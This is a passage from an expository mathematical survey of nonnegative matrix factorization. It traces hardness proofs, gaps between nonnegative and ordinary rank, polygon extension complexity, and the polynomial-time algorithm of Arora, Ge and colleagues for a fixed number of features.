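The first three kinds of point tightly restrict the simplex. The origin is a corner of the polyhedron, so it must be a corner of the simplex. Each clause point lies on an edge of the polyhedron that starts at the origin, so another corner of the simplex must lie on that edge, at or beyond the point. This fixes the origin and q other corners to these positions or edges, leaving 3p corners to place.

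The four gadget points of variable xᵢ have zeros in the coordinates of all other variables. No corner has negative coordinates, so only corners with zeros in those places can contribute to the four points. The points span three dimensions in (sᵢ, tᵢ, uᵢ), so at least three such corners must have a positive coordinate there. With 3p corners left for p variables, each variable gets exactly three. After division by uᵢ, these three corners form a triangle in the unit square that contains the four gadget points. It must be either the left triangle, which stands for "xᵢ is false", or the right one, which stands for "xᵢ is true".

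Two more kinds of inequality connect the variables to the clauses:

- vⱼ ≥ 2tᵢ − 2sᵢ − uᵢ if clause j contains xᵢ
- vⱼ ≥ sᵢ − 2tᵢ if clause j contains not-xᵢ

Since vⱼ is never negative, these inequalities matter only where the right-hand side is positive. For each inequality, that happens at exactly one of the two triangles' six corners.

| Literal in clause j | Triangle | Corner where the bound is positive | Consequence there |
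|---|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | left (xᵢ is false) | (0, 1) | vⱼ ≥ uᵢ |
| not-xᵢ | right (xᵢ is true) | (1, 0) | vⱼ ≥ uᵢ |

So a false literal forces one corner of its variable's triangle to have a vⱼ at least as large as its uᵢ, while a true literal imposes no constraint.

The check point has sᵢ = tᵢ = 1/(4p) and uᵢ = 1/(2p) for every variable, which is the centre of each square. Its clause coordinates are all 2.5/(8p). In either triangle, the only way to write the centre as a weighted average of the corners is to give weight 1/4 to each corner on the long vertical edge and 1/2 to the remaining corner. The two corners in the table are both on vertical edges, so each supplies a quarter of the check point's uᵢ, or 1/(8p). A corner whose literal is false also supplies at least 1/(8p) to vⱼ, so three false literals in one clause would make vⱼ at least 3/(8p). No corner has a negative coordinate to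 offset this, so the simplex would not contain the check point. Hence every clause has at most two false literals, and the triangles give a setting that makes the formula true.

For the formula "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", p = 3 and q = 1, and the check point has v₁ = 2.5/24. If all three variables are false, their corners contribute at least 3/24, which exceeds v₁. If x₁ is true, the other two variables' corners can contribute exactly 2/24, and the corner on the clause's own edge supplies the missing 0.5/24.

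Conversely, a satisfying assignment always yields a simplex. The assignment determines the triangle for each variable, and the triangle's three corners have uᵢ = 5/8. Each vⱼ is 5/8 at the corners where the table requires it and zero at the others. The q clause corners lie very far out on their edges. When the check point is written as a weighted average of the simplex's corners, the variables' corners have total weight 4/5. A small part of the remaining fifth goes to the clause corners, which bring the v coordinates up to their required values, and the rest goes to the origin. The same kind of calculation shows that the simplex contains the gadget points.

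The construction gives a matrix with 4p + q + 2 rows, 6p + 4q columns and rank 3p + q + 1. The one-clause formula becomes a 15-by-22 matrix of rank 11, and the settings that satisfy the formula correspond to factorizations with 11 features.

### How far the theorem reaches

Exact factorization is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it remains hard even when the matrix entries are whole numbers no larger than a fixed power of the matrix's size. This follows because no entry of the matrix above exceeds 16p after we rescale the rows to clear denominators. Some other NP-hard problems are hard only when their inputs contain enormous numbers. For example, a simple table-filling method can quickly solve the problem of splitting a list of weights into two groups of equal total when the weights are small.

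The number of features, however, has to grow. With at most 11 features, the formula can have only three variables and one clause, which is trivial to satisfy. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) lists the exact problem as solvable in polynomial time for every fixed r.

NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm gives a wrong answer on some matrices, but those matrices may be as contrived as the ones built from formulas. The theorem does not establish whether a particular table of word counts is hard to factor, or whether hard tables are common.

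Vavasis's result also does not show that the problem is in NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The obvious proof would be W and H, but their entries might be irrational or too long to write down. Shitov (2016), in *A Universality Theorem for Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, points out that several well-known works cite Vavasis for NP-completeness, which requires both hardness and membership in NP, although Vavasis had explicitly left membership open. *A Universality Theorem for Nested Polytopes* (2019) still listed membership as an open question for the intermediate simplex problem.

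### An earlier proof about automata

A proof that nonnegative rank is hard to compute predates Vavasis's. While finishing a short proof of the same result for *The nonnegative rank of a matrix*, Shitov (2016) found a similar argument in a 1993 paper by Jiang and Ravikumar, *Minimal NFA Problems Are Hard*. That paper is about finding the smallest finite automaton (a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time) for a given task. One of its lemmas concerns the normal set basis problem, which is to find the fewest building blocks such that every set in a given collection is a union of non-overlapping blocks.

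This becomes a factorization problem when the collection is written as a 0/1 matrix X with one row per set and one column per element. The blocks are the rows of H, and each row of W marks the blocks that one set uses. Those blocks never overlap, so their sum has no entry above one, and X = WH. The smallest possible number of blocks is the binary rank of X, which is the smallest inner dimension for which W and H can both consist of zeros and ones.

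Such a factorization is nonnegative, so the binary rank is at least the nonnegative rank, but the two can differ. *Nonnegative Rank vs. Binary Rank* (Watson, 2016) proved that they agree for 0/1 matrices of nonnegative rank at most three, and found a matrix with nonnegative rank four and binary rank five. Hardness of the binary rank therefore does not by itself imply hardness of the nonnegative rank, and one has to look at the particular matrices in the proof.

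Björklund and Martens (2011), in *The Tractability Frontier for NFA Minimization*, give the reduction in full. It starts from a graph and asks for a vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge. Finding a smallest one is NP-hard. Each vertex i becomes a set {xᵢ, yᵢ}. Each edge between i and j gets four elements of its own, a, b, d and e, and five sets:

{xᵢ, a, b}, {yⱼ, b, d}, {yᵢ, d, e}, {xⱼ, a, e} and {a, b, d, e}.

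If vertex i is in the cover, we split its set into the two blocks {xᵢ} and {yᵢ}, which adds one block. Four more blocks are then enough for all five sets of the edge. Two of them are {a, b} and {d, e}, which together make {a, b, d, e} and combine with {xᵢ} and {yᵢ} to form {xᵢ, a, b} and {yᵢ, d, e}. The other two blocks are the edge's remaining two sets. A symmetric choice works if j is in the cover. An edge with neither end in the cover needs five blocks. A graph with N vertices and E edges therefore has a vertex cover of size k exactly when N + 4E + k blocks are enough.

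Björklund and Martens also proved that allowing overlaps does not reduce the number of blocks these instances need. If N + 4E + k overlapping blocks suffice, so do N + 4E + k disjoint ones. The smallest number of blocks with overlaps allowed is the rectangle covering bound. The nonnegative rank always lies between that bound and the binary rank, so here it equals both, and computing it would give the size of the smallest vertex cover.

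These reductions show that the nonnegative rank is hard to compute, but they leave open whether matrices whose nonnegative rank equals their ordinary rank are easy to recognise. Shitov describes Vavasis's theorem as the stronger result for this reason. It shows that deciding whether a factorization of that size exists is hard, even though we know how many features to look for and any such factorization is minimal, because the nonnegative rank is never below the ordinary rank.

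### Matrices of zeros and ones

The matrices in the 1993 reduction contain only zeros and ones, so restricting the entries to these two values does not make the nonnegative rank easy to compute. Baeckelant and colleagues credit this fact to Shitov, whose shorter proof uses the 4-by-4 matrix from 1974 that has rank three and nonnegative rank four.

Shitov starts from a graph and asks for the smallest number of cliques, sets of vertices that are all connected to each other, that together include every vertex. The corresponding matrix has a row and a column for each vertex, with ones on the diagonal and zeros wherever two vertices are not connected. The other entries are free to take any value from 0 to 1. By the fooling set argument, a rank-one term can be positive at the diagonal entries of two vertices only if they are connected, so each term covers the diagonal entries of a clique. Conversely,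 a block of ones for each clique gives a valid way to fill in the matrix. So the smallest nonnegative rank over all ways of filling in the free entries equals the smallest number of cliques.

A device then replaces each free entry with ordinary zeros and ones. Consider this matrix, whose lower right part is the 4-by-4 example:

```
α 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 0 0
0 1 0 1 0
0 0 1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1
```

There are two ways to produce the four ones at the end of the top row from the rows below. Adding the second row to the fifth also puts a one in the leftmost column, while adding the third to the fourth puts a zero there. A weighted average of the two sums can put any value α between 0 and 1 in that column without using a new feature. The matrix has nonnegative rank four for exactly these values of α.

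So we can replace a free entry with a one and attach four new rows and four new columns of this kind. If the free entry would have been 0.3, the new part adds the other 0.7. Each replacement raises the nonnegative rank by exactly four. Every edge has two free entries, so a graph with N vertices and E edges becomes a 0/1 matrix with N + 8E rows and columns. Its nonnegative rank is 8E plus the smallest number of cliques needed to cover the vertices. For three vertices in a row, which two cliques can cover, this gives a 19-by-19 matrix of nonnegative rank 18.

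### Finding one missing feature

Vavasis also identified a part of the problem that is easy. Suppose we know all corners of the simplex except the last one, g_d. It has to lie in the polyhedron, which is a set of linear inequalities. It must also allow the simplex to contain each data point x, which means

x = λ₁g₁ + … + λ_d g_d

for nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λ_d that add up to one. The term λ_d g_d is a product of two unknowns, so this equation is not linear. If λ_d is zero, the known corners already cover x, and x places no condition on g_d. Otherwise we can divide by λ_d:

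(1/λ_d)x = (λ₁/λ_d)g₁ + … + (λ_{d−1}/λ_d)g_{d−1} + g_d.

If we treat 1/λ_d and the ratios λ₁/λ_d, …, λ_{d−1}/λ_d as the unknowns, both the equation and the condition that the weights add up to one are linear. A linear program can therefore find the missing corner or show that none exists. In matrix terms, we can find the last feature in polynomial time once we know the others.

This suggests a search method that starts with a simplex large enough to contain all the points, though it may stick out of the polyhedron. The method then moves one corner at a time to the allowed position closest to the polyhedron, which is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. It can get stuck because the allowed positions for each corner depend on the other corners. In the unit square with its four points, if two corners are at (0, 0) and (0, 1), the linear program finds (1, ½), the only third corner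 that completes a valid triangle. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) each belong to a valid triangle, but no valid triangle contains both.

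## 2009–2020: how far nonnegative rank can exceed ordinary rank

The ordinary rank is easy to compute and never exceeds the nonnegative rank, but it can badly underestimate the number of features. No fixed multiple of the ordinary rank bounds the nonnegative rank, even for matrices of rank three. Gillis and Glineur note that if W and H are filled with random nonnegative numbers, their product has ordinary rank r with probability one (as long as r is at most min(m, n)), so the two ranks agree. The known examples of large gaps between the two ranks come from geometry.

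### Squared distances on a line

Put n points on a line at the positions 1, 2, …, n, and let X(i, j) = (i − j)² be the squared distance between points i and j. Expanding the square gives

(i − j)² = i² · 1 + (−2i) · j + 1 · j².

X is therefore the product of an n-by-3 matrix with rows (i², −2i, 1) and a 3-by-n matrix with columns (1, j, j²), so its rank is at most three. For n ≥ 3 the rank is exactly three, because the top-left 3-by-3 block has determinant 8. The entries −2i are negative, so this is not a nonnegative factorization.

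In 2009 LeRoy Beasley and Thomas Laffey proved that the nonnegative rank of these matrices grows without limit. Their bound depends only on the zeros, which are exactly the diagonal entries. Suppose X = WH with r features, and let F(i) be the set of features that data point i uses with a positive coefficient. Since X(j, j) = 0, every feature in F(j) has a zero in column j. If F(i) were contained in F(j) for some i ≠ j, every feature in F(i) would also have a zero in column j, and X(i, j) would be zero. But X(i, j) is positive, so none of these sets contains another.

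None of the n sets F(1), …, F(n) therefore contains another. A theorem of Sperner limits how many subsets of r things can have this property. The maximum is the number of subsets of size r/2, rounded down, so

n ≤ C(r, ⌊r/2⌋).

Nine features have 126 subsets of size four, so 127 data points need at least ten features. The bound grows only like log₂ n, and no argument from the zeros alone can improve it, because r rectangles can cover every entry off the diagonal while avoiding the diagonal itself. Each i gets its own set F(i) of ⌊r/2⌋ features, and the rectangle for feature k consists of all rows i with k in F(i) and all columns j with k not in F(j).

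### A proof that counted the wrong corners

Beasley and Laffey conjectured that the nonnegative rank of an n-by-n distance matrix is always n. In *On the Nonnegative Rank of Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2009), Lin and Chu published a proof for any n different positions on the line. The proof first scales each data point so that its entries sum to one, which places the data points in a plane. Only data point i has a zero as its ith entry, so it cannot be a weighted average of the others. All n data points are therefore corners of their convex hull. Lin and Chu concluded that any polytope containing them needs at least n corners.

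That does not follow, because the argument counts the corners of the inner polytope, and a polytope around it can have fewer, just as a large triangle can contain a square. Within the plane, there is too little room around the inner polytope for one with fewer corners, but the features may lie outside the plane. In *On the Nonnegative Rank of Euclidean Distance Matrices, II*, Chu (2010) acknowledged that the proof had overlooked this possibility and credited Shengyu Zhang with finding the flaw.

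Gillis and Glineur refuted the conjecture with a factorization of the 6-by-6 matrix that uses five features:

```
 0  1  4  9 16 25       5 0 1 0 0
 1  0  1  4  9 16       3 0 0 1 0       0 0 0 1 3 5
 4  1  0  1  4  9   =   1 0 0 0 1   ×   5 3 1 0 0 0
 9  4  1  0  1  4       0 1 0 0 1       0 1 4 4 1 0
16  9  4  1  0  1       0 3 0 1 0       1 0 1 1 0 1
25 16  9  4  1  0       0 5 1 0 0       4 1 0 0 1 4
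```

Chu still argued that the nonnegative rank is n for almost every choice of positions. Chu added one point to an existing set and found more equations than unknowns, but treated the factorization for the existing points as fixed, when it can vary too. Experiments seemed to support the claim. Gillis and Glineur tried several matrices with random positions, of sizes up to 12 by 12, and restarted standard algorithms 1,000 times without finding a factorization with n − 1 features. However, a 2013 theorem of Shitov about all rank-three matrices implies that such factorizations exist whenever n is at least seven. *Dagstuhl Report 13082* (2013), a list of open problems from a seminar on nonnegative rank, notes that the theorem settles the question about random positions.

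### Folding the line in half

The five-feature factorization comes from folding the line at its midpoint. Measure positions from the middle, so that the six points are at −5/2, −3/2, −1/2, 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2. For two points p and q on the same side, (p − q)² equals (|p| − |q|)². For points on opposite sides,

(p − q)² = (|p| − |q|)² + 2|p| · 2|q|.

The first term is the squared distance after folding. The second is a correction that appears only in the block with rows on the left and columns on the right, and in the opposite block. The correction has rank one in each of these two blocks, so two features supply all of it. These features are the first two rows of H above, which contain the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5.

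After folding, mirror-image points coincide, so their rows are identical and the remaining table needs no more features than the distance matrix of three points. Its rows are the last three rows of H.

Gillis and Glineur folded once, which gives a bound of 2 + ⌈n/2⌉, and suspected that the true number was much smaller. The folding can be repeated because the folded points are again equally spaced. Each fold adds two features and halves the number of points, rounding up. A single point needs no features, because its distance to itself is zero. The nonnegative rank is therefore at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉. Pavel Hrubeš published a bound of the same form in 2012, which *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives as 2 log n + 2. For 1,024 points, the conjectured number of features was 1,024, but the true number is between 13 and 20.

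### Features in the span of the data

Lin and Chu's conclusion does hold for what Gillis and Glineur call the restricted nonnegative rank. This is an upper bound on the nonnegative rank, obtained by requiring each feature to be a linear combination of the data points.

For a distance matrix, the restricted nonnegative rank is n. The flat is a plane, and the outer polytope is a polygon with one side for each column. Data point i has a single zero, in column i, so it lies on side i, strictly between that side's ends. Any polygon that contains the data and stays inside the outer polygon touches side i at data point i, so it must have a corner on side i, either at that point or before it in clockwise order. These n corners are all different.

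If we allow features outside the flat, their convex hull is a solid, and the flat cuts it in a slice. The slice contains the data and lies in the simplex, so its corners are valid features within the span, and the restricted number is at most the number of these corners. Extra dimensions can help because a slice can have more corners than the solid. Gillis and Glineur proved that any slice of a solid with r corners has at most C(r, ⌊r/2⌋) corners, the number in Sperner's theorem. So features outside the span can reduce the count exponentially but no further, and the folded distance matrices come within a factor of about two of that limit. An algorithm that looks for features only among combinations of the data points would need 1,024 features where 20 are enough.

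Slicing also shows when extra dimensions do not help. If the restricted number is at most one more than the ordinary rank, it equals the nonnegative rank, because a smaller factorization would have as many features as the ordinary rank, and we saw that all of its features would then lie in the span. For rank three, the two numbers are also equal when the restricted number is five. Four features form at most a tetrahedron, and a plane cuts a tetrahedron in a triangle or a quadrilateral, so a matrix that needs five features in the plane still needs five when features may lie outside it. The nonnegative rank can first be smaller when the restricted number is six, as it is for both the regular hexagon and the 6-by-6 distance matrix.

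For the slack matrix of a polytope, the inner polytope fills the whole outer slice, so if the features must lie in the span, every corner of the polytope must be a feature. The cube's slack matrix, with the eight corners as data points and the six facets as columns, therefore has restricted nonnegative rank eight, although its rank is four. Its nonnegative rank is six, because X = XI has six features and no rectangle covers more than four of the 24 positive entries. Transposing the matrix makes the data points the six corners of an octahedron and lowers the restricted nonnegative rank to six. Unlike the nonnegative rank, the restricted nonnegative rank depends on whether the rows or the columns are the data points.

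Keeping the features in the span makes the problem easy for rank three. Aggarwal and colleagues had already solved the corresponding problem for nested polygons:

1. Start at a point on the boundary of the outer polygon.
2. Draw a line that just touches the inner polygon, and follow it to the boundary again.
3. Repeat from there until the path has gone all the way around. The stopping points are the corners of a valid polygon with at most one corner too many.
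4. Slide the starting point along the boundary to see whether one corner can go. Only finitely many positions need checking, namely the outer polygon's corners and the places where the line begins to touch a different corner of the inner polygon.

The algorithm takes on the order of (m + n) log min(m, n) steps. For matrices of rank three, it also decides whether the nonnegative rank equals the rank, by checking whether the polygon it finds is a triangle. For every fixed rank of four or more, computing the restricted nonnegative rank is NP-hard.

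### Polygons

The slack matrix of a polygon has rank three, and by Yannakakis's theorem its nonnegative rank is the polygon's extension complexity. These slack matrices are also the worst case among matrices of rank three. If X has rank three and n columns, its outer polytope is a polygon with at most n corners. Features that generate these corners also generate every data point inside the polygon, so the nonnegative rank of X is at most that of the polygon's slack matrix.

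Regular polygons need very few facets, because we can fold them too. Take a line of symmetry with at least half of the corners on or above it, and let K be the convex hull of those corners. Describe each point by its position s along the line and its height t above it. If K is the shadow of some polytope, add a coordinate u with −t ≤ u ≤ t to that polytope, and project to (s, u). The new shadow consists of K, its mirror image and all the points between them, which is the whole polygon. This adds two facets. Folding the regular hexagon once leaves a triangle with three facets, and adding two gives the prism with slanted ends from the 1991–1993 section. Repeated folding shows that a regular n-gon is the shadow of a polytope with at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ facets. At least log₂ n facets are necessary, since the polygon's corners all have different zero patterns.

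Most polygons have no such symmetry. Samuel Fiorini, Thomas Rothvoss and Hans Raj Tiwary proved in 2011 that some n-gons need on the order of √n facets, which follows from counting parameters. A polytope with r facets has at most r − 1 dimensions, so at most r² numbers describe its inequalities and at most 2r more describe its projection to the plane. Specifying an n-gon takes 2n coordinates, so if 2n exceeds r² + 2r, almost no n-gon is the projection of a polytope with r facets. A typical polygon with 1,000 corners therefore needs at least 44 facets, while the regular one needs at most 20. A similar count gives order √n for distance matrices with generic positions, so the logarithmic bound depends on the even spacing.

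Until 2013 nobody could rule out that, for large n, the slack matrix of some n-gon has nonnegative rank n. Shitov's *An upper bound for nonnegative rank* (2013) showed that the slack matrix of any heptagon has nonnegative rank at most six. By the argument about outer polygons, the same is true of every rank-three matrix with seven columns. Splitting a rank-three matrix with n columns into groups of seven and factoring each group separately gives a bound of ⌈6n/7⌉. Arnau Padrol and Julian Pfeifle reached the same bound independently.

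Shitov later lowered the upper bound to order n^(2/3), which *Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) lists as still the best known for all polygons. *Extension complexity of low-dimensional polytopes* (Kwan, Sauermann and Zhao, 2020) proved that order √n is enough when all corners lie on a circle, and conjectured that it is enough for every polygon. For a polygon with a million corners, this would lower the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Together with Padrol's work, the 2020 paper also shows that random polygons need order √n on average.

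Black and colleagues proposed a new route to the conjecture. They write a polygon P as a kind of difference between two other polygons, R and Q, where R consists of all sums of a point of P and a point of Q. The maximum of a linear function over P is its maximum over R minus its maximum over Q, so two linear programs can replace one. They proved that the worst n-gon needs order √n facets in total across the two programs. The conjecture would follow if, for polygons, two programs were never much smaller than one. In higher dimensions they can be much smaller. One family of polytopes, built from graphs on n vertices, has extension complexity exponential in n, but two programs with a total of order n⁸ facets suffice.

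The bound of n^(2/3) also means that, for large n, the nonnegative rank of a rank-three matrix stays far below the trivial maximum of n. Matrices of slightly larger rank can come close to that maximum. Kwan, Sauermann and Zhao constructed n-by-n matrices with nonnegative rank n^(1−o(1)) and ordinary rank only n^(o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The entries are values of a polynomial with few terms. Each term contributes one rank-one matrix, possibly with negative entries, so the ordinary rank is low. The zeros are placed so that any cover of the positive entries needs a great many rectangles.

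### Tables of zeros and ones

For matrices of zeros and ones, the ordinary rank does limit the nonnegative rank. If such a matrix has rank d, it has d linearly independent columns, and every other column is a linear combination of them. Each row is therefore determined by its d entries in those columns, so there are at most 2ᵈ different rows. Repeated rows don't increase the nonnegative rank, so it is also at most 2ᵈ.

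The log-rank conjecture, which László Lovász and Michael Saks posed in 1988, implies that the true limit is far lower. It concerns two parties who want to determine an entry of a 0/1 matrix X, this time without a hint, when one knows the entry's row and the other knows its column. The conjecture is that the number of bits they must exchange is at most a fixed power of log rank(X). Moitra points out that this is equivalent to the existence of a constant c such that log rank+(X) is at most of order (log rank(X))^c for every 0/1 matrix X.

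One direction of the equivalence has a short proof. A protocol that exchanges D bits divides the table X into at most 2ᴰ rectangles, each with all entries equal. The rectangles of ones do not overlap, so X is a sum of at most 2ᴰ rank-one tables of zeros and ones. The same argument bounds the binary rank, and *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank* (2026) states the conjecture in terms of binary rank instead.

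The best upper bound is still far above the conjectured one. Benny Sudakov and István Tomon proved that order √rank(X) bits are always enough, as *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4ᵈ log‖f̂‖₁) for Boolean Functions* (2026) records. This removed a logarithmic factor from Shachar Lovett's earlier bound. For a 0/1 matrix of rank d, it lowers the upper bound on the nonnegative rank from 2ᵈ to 2^O(√d). The conjecture would lower the exponent further, to a power of log d.

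Raz and Spieker ruled out c = 1, and *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (2026) shows that c must be at least two. It constructs 0/1 matrices whose ones can be divided into 2 to the power O(k) non-overlapping rectangles, so the rank is at most 2 to the power O(k), but covering the zeros takes at least 2 to the power Ω(k²) rectangles. (O and Ω mean "at most" and "at least" up to a constant factor.) Swapping zeros and ones changes the rank by at most one. The swapped matrix's ones are the original zeros, so by the rectangle covering bound its log rank+ is at least of order (log rank)².

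The log-rank conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to *The Odd Shift is not sofic in dimensions d ≥ 3* (2026). Neither it nor the question about polygons is among the 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science that *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as of October 7.

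## 2011–2012: polynomial time when the number of features is fixed

The number of features in Vavasis's hardness proof grows with the length of the formula, so the proof does not settle how hard the problem is when the number of features is fixed. The polygon algorithm from the previous section solves the three-feature case in polynomial time. For four or more features, the only complete method in 2010 was Cohen and Rothblum's, whose running time is exponential in the number of data points. In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed number of features. In April 2012 Moitra, one of the algorithm's four inventors, published a second algorithm whose running time has a much smaller exponent.

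Like Cohen and Rothblum, they translate the problem into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. What changes is the number of unknowns.

### Why unknowns cost more than equations

Suppose we have p polynomials in one unknown, each of degree at most D, and we want a point where they have certain signs. Together they have at most Dp roots, which cut the line into at most Dp + 1 intervals. No polynomial changes sign inside an interval, so we only need to test the roots and one point from each interval, about 2Dp points. With k unknowns, the surfaces where the polynomials vanish cut the space into at most roughly (Dp)ᵏ regions. The best algorithms find a point in each region in time about (Dp)ᵏ, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

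Faster methods took decades to develop. According to Basu (2014), in *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry*, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time of Tarski's original method. A later technique, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes time (Dp) to the power 2^O(k). The critical points method, which Grigoriev and Vorobjov pioneered and Renegar developed further, reduces the exponent to O(k). Ignoring constants, the exponent for 18 unknowns is 262,144 with cylindrical decomposition and 18 with critical points.

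In this bound, the number of conditions is in the base and the number of unknowns is in the exponent. The running time therefore stays polynomial as the data grows, provided that new data adds only conditions. In Cohen and Rothblum's system, however, each new data point also adds r unknowns, which are its coefficients. To get polynomial time for fixed r, all the coefficients and features must be expressed in terms of a set of unknowns whose size depends only on r.

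### The equal-rank case: two small matrices

Vavasis had already reduced the case where the number of features r equals the rank of X to finding one r-by-r matrix Q. Given an ordinary factorization X = W₀H₀, every exact nonnegative factorization with r features has W = W₀Q⁻¹ and H = QH₀, so a single linear map takes all the data points to their coefficients.

Arora and colleagues treat Q⁻¹ and Q as two separate unknown matrices. This doubles the count, but it keeps ratios of polynomials out of the conditions. They look for

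W = W₀S and H = TH₀

for two r-by-r matrices S and T. Their 2r² entries are the only unknowns, and the conditions on them are:

- W₀S has no negative entry (mr linear inequalities);
- TH₀ has no negative entry (rn linear inequalities);
- W₀STH₀ = X (mn equations of degree two).

Conversely, any S and T that meet these conditions give an exact nonnegative factorization.

For 1,000 data points of length 100 and three features, there are 103,300 conditions and 18 unknowns instead of 3,300. Doubling the number of data points now multiplies the bound on the running time by only a constant, which is 2¹⁸ if the exponent is exactly 18. In general, Arora and colleagues decide the equal-rank case in time (mn)^O(r²).

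### Dependent features and ambiguous explanations

Arora and colleagues also argue that the equal-rank case is the natural one for data analysis. They start from a lemma of Johann Radon about linearly dependent vectors.

Suppose the features are scaled so that the entries of each sum to one, and that c₁h₁ + … + cᵣhᵣ = 0 with the cₖ not all zero. Adding up the entries on both sides gives c₁ + … + cᵣ = 0, so some cₖ are positive, some are negative, and the two groups have the same total in absolute value. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by that total gives a point that is a weighted average of some of the features and also of others, with no feature in both groups.

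The 4-by-4 matrix from 1974 is an example. If its rows are the topics, as in the factorization X = IX, a document with word counts (1, 1, 1, 1) is a mixture of topics 1 and 4 and equally a mixture of topics 2 and 3, so there is no way to group it by topic. Arora and colleagues conclude that it would be unnatural not to require linearly independent features. They add that any reasonable random process for mixing the features would almost surely produce data of the same rank as the features. With r independent features, X then has rank r, which is the equal-rank case.

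The lemma guarantees that some ambiguous point exists, but not that it occurs in the data. The five features of the regular hexagon are dependent, since

h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + 2h₄ + h₅.

Yet each of the hexagon's six corners has only one coefficient vector, because replacing one side of this equation with the other would make some coefficient negative. The centre, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), has more than one, since it equals both h₃ + h₄ + h₅ and ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₅). So the coefficients of particular data points can be ambiguous, while the features themselves may still be well determined.

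Requiring the nonnegative rank to equal the rank would also exclude the slack matrix of every polytope except a simplex. An algorithm for the nonnegative rank of arbitrary matrices must handle dependent features.

### One map is no longer enough

Let s be the rank of H, and suppose s is less than r. A data point may now have many coefficient vectors, and no single linear map gives nonnegative coefficients for all data points, but a few maps are enough. If a data point uses linearly dependent features, we can shift its coefficients along the dependence until one reaches zero, and repeat until the features still in use are independent. We can then add unused features to form a basis, meaning a set of s independent features.

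For each basis, a fixed linear map takes any data point to its coefficients in that basis and gives all other features the coefficient zero. Each basis is a subset of the r features, so there are at most 2ʳ bases, and at most 2ʳ maps produce all of W, however many data points there are.

A point can lie in the cones of several bases, so Arora and colleagues need a rule for choosing one. They number the features, list the bases in dictionary order, and give each data point the first basis whose cone contains it, which they call the point's minimal basis.

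For the regular hexagon, H has rank four, and any four of the five features form a basis. If we add the centre as a seventh data point, the rule gives this division:

| Basis | Data points that use it |
|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, −1) |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₅ | (0, 1), (−1, −1), centre |
| h₁, h₂, h₄, h₅ | (−1, 0) |
| h₁, h₃, h₄, h₅ | none |
| h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅ | none |

The corner (−1, 0) equals h₄ + 2h₅, so its basis must contain both h₄ and h₅. The third basis is the first that contains both. The centre lies in the cones of the second, fourth and fifth bases, so the rule assigns it to the second.

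### Why only polynomially many divisions need trying

The polynomial system depends on which map applies to each data point. The features are still unknown at this stage, so the algorithm has to try different assignments of maps to data points. With five maps and 1,000 data points there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, far too many to try, but the dictionary rule eliminates almost all of them.

A data point lies in the cone of a basis exactly when its s coefficients in that basis are all nonnegative. Each coefficient is a linear function of the data point, so each condition places the point on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The points that use the first basis are therefore those on the correct side of s hyperplanes. The points that use the second basis are the remaining points on the correct side of another s hyperplanes, and so on. Arora and colleagues call such a division a simplicial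 partition. Without the rule that each point uses the first basis whose cone contains it, a point in two cones could use either basis, and each such point would double the number of divisions.

In r dimensions, a hyperplane can split m points into two groups in at most on the order of mʳ ways. For example, a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space can split 1,000 points in at most 999,002 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways. A simplicial partition involves at most r2ʳ hyperplanes, so there are at most about m to the power r²2ʳ such partitions, which is polynomial in m for fixed r.

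The algorithm needs a way to list the partitions as well as a bound on their number. Arora and colleagues use the data points to describe the hyperplanes. Any hyperplane can be moved, without any point crossing it, until it touches as many independent data points as possible. The touched points then fix its position, which determines which side every point not on the hyperplane lies on. For the points on it, the procedure repeats in one dimension fewer. A short list of data points and signs therefore describes each possible separation, and the algorithm goes through all such lists. An earlier method by Hwang and Rothblum worked only for data in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains an unusually large number of points.

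The columns of X need the same treatment. Starting from any factorization X = WH, the construction replaces W with a matrix W′ that follows the dictionary rule with respect to H. It then replaces H with a matrix H′ that follows the rule with respect to W′, with the columns of X as the data points. The product W′H′ is still X. W′ and H′ each require at most 2ʳ maps with r² entries per map, so there are at most 2r²2ʳ unknowns. For each pair of partitions, the algorithm sets up a system of degree two and uses a solver to check whether it has a solution. Any solution gives an exact nonnegative factorization with r features, and if no system has a solution, no such factorization exists. The total time is (mn)^O(r²2ʳ).

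The r²2ʳ term in the exponent of the running time is 72 for three features and 102,400 for ten, so the algorithm can be very slow even though it runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of features.

### Moitra's stable factorizations

Reducing the number of maps would not help much, because some sets of features need exponentially many. Moitra's example places the features at the corners of a cross-polytope, the generalisation of the octahedron to higher dimensions. An octahedron has six corners and eight triangular faces. Each map covers one tetrahedron whose corners are among these six, and which contains only two of the faces, so covering the octahedron takes at least four maps. A ten-dimensional cross-polytope has 20 corners and 1,024 facets, so a set of 20 features can require at least 512 maps.

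Moitra instead uses the fact that the maps are closely related. A data point's coefficients in a basis come from inverting a block of H, and the blocks for different bases overlap, so he does not need a separate unknown for every entry of every map.

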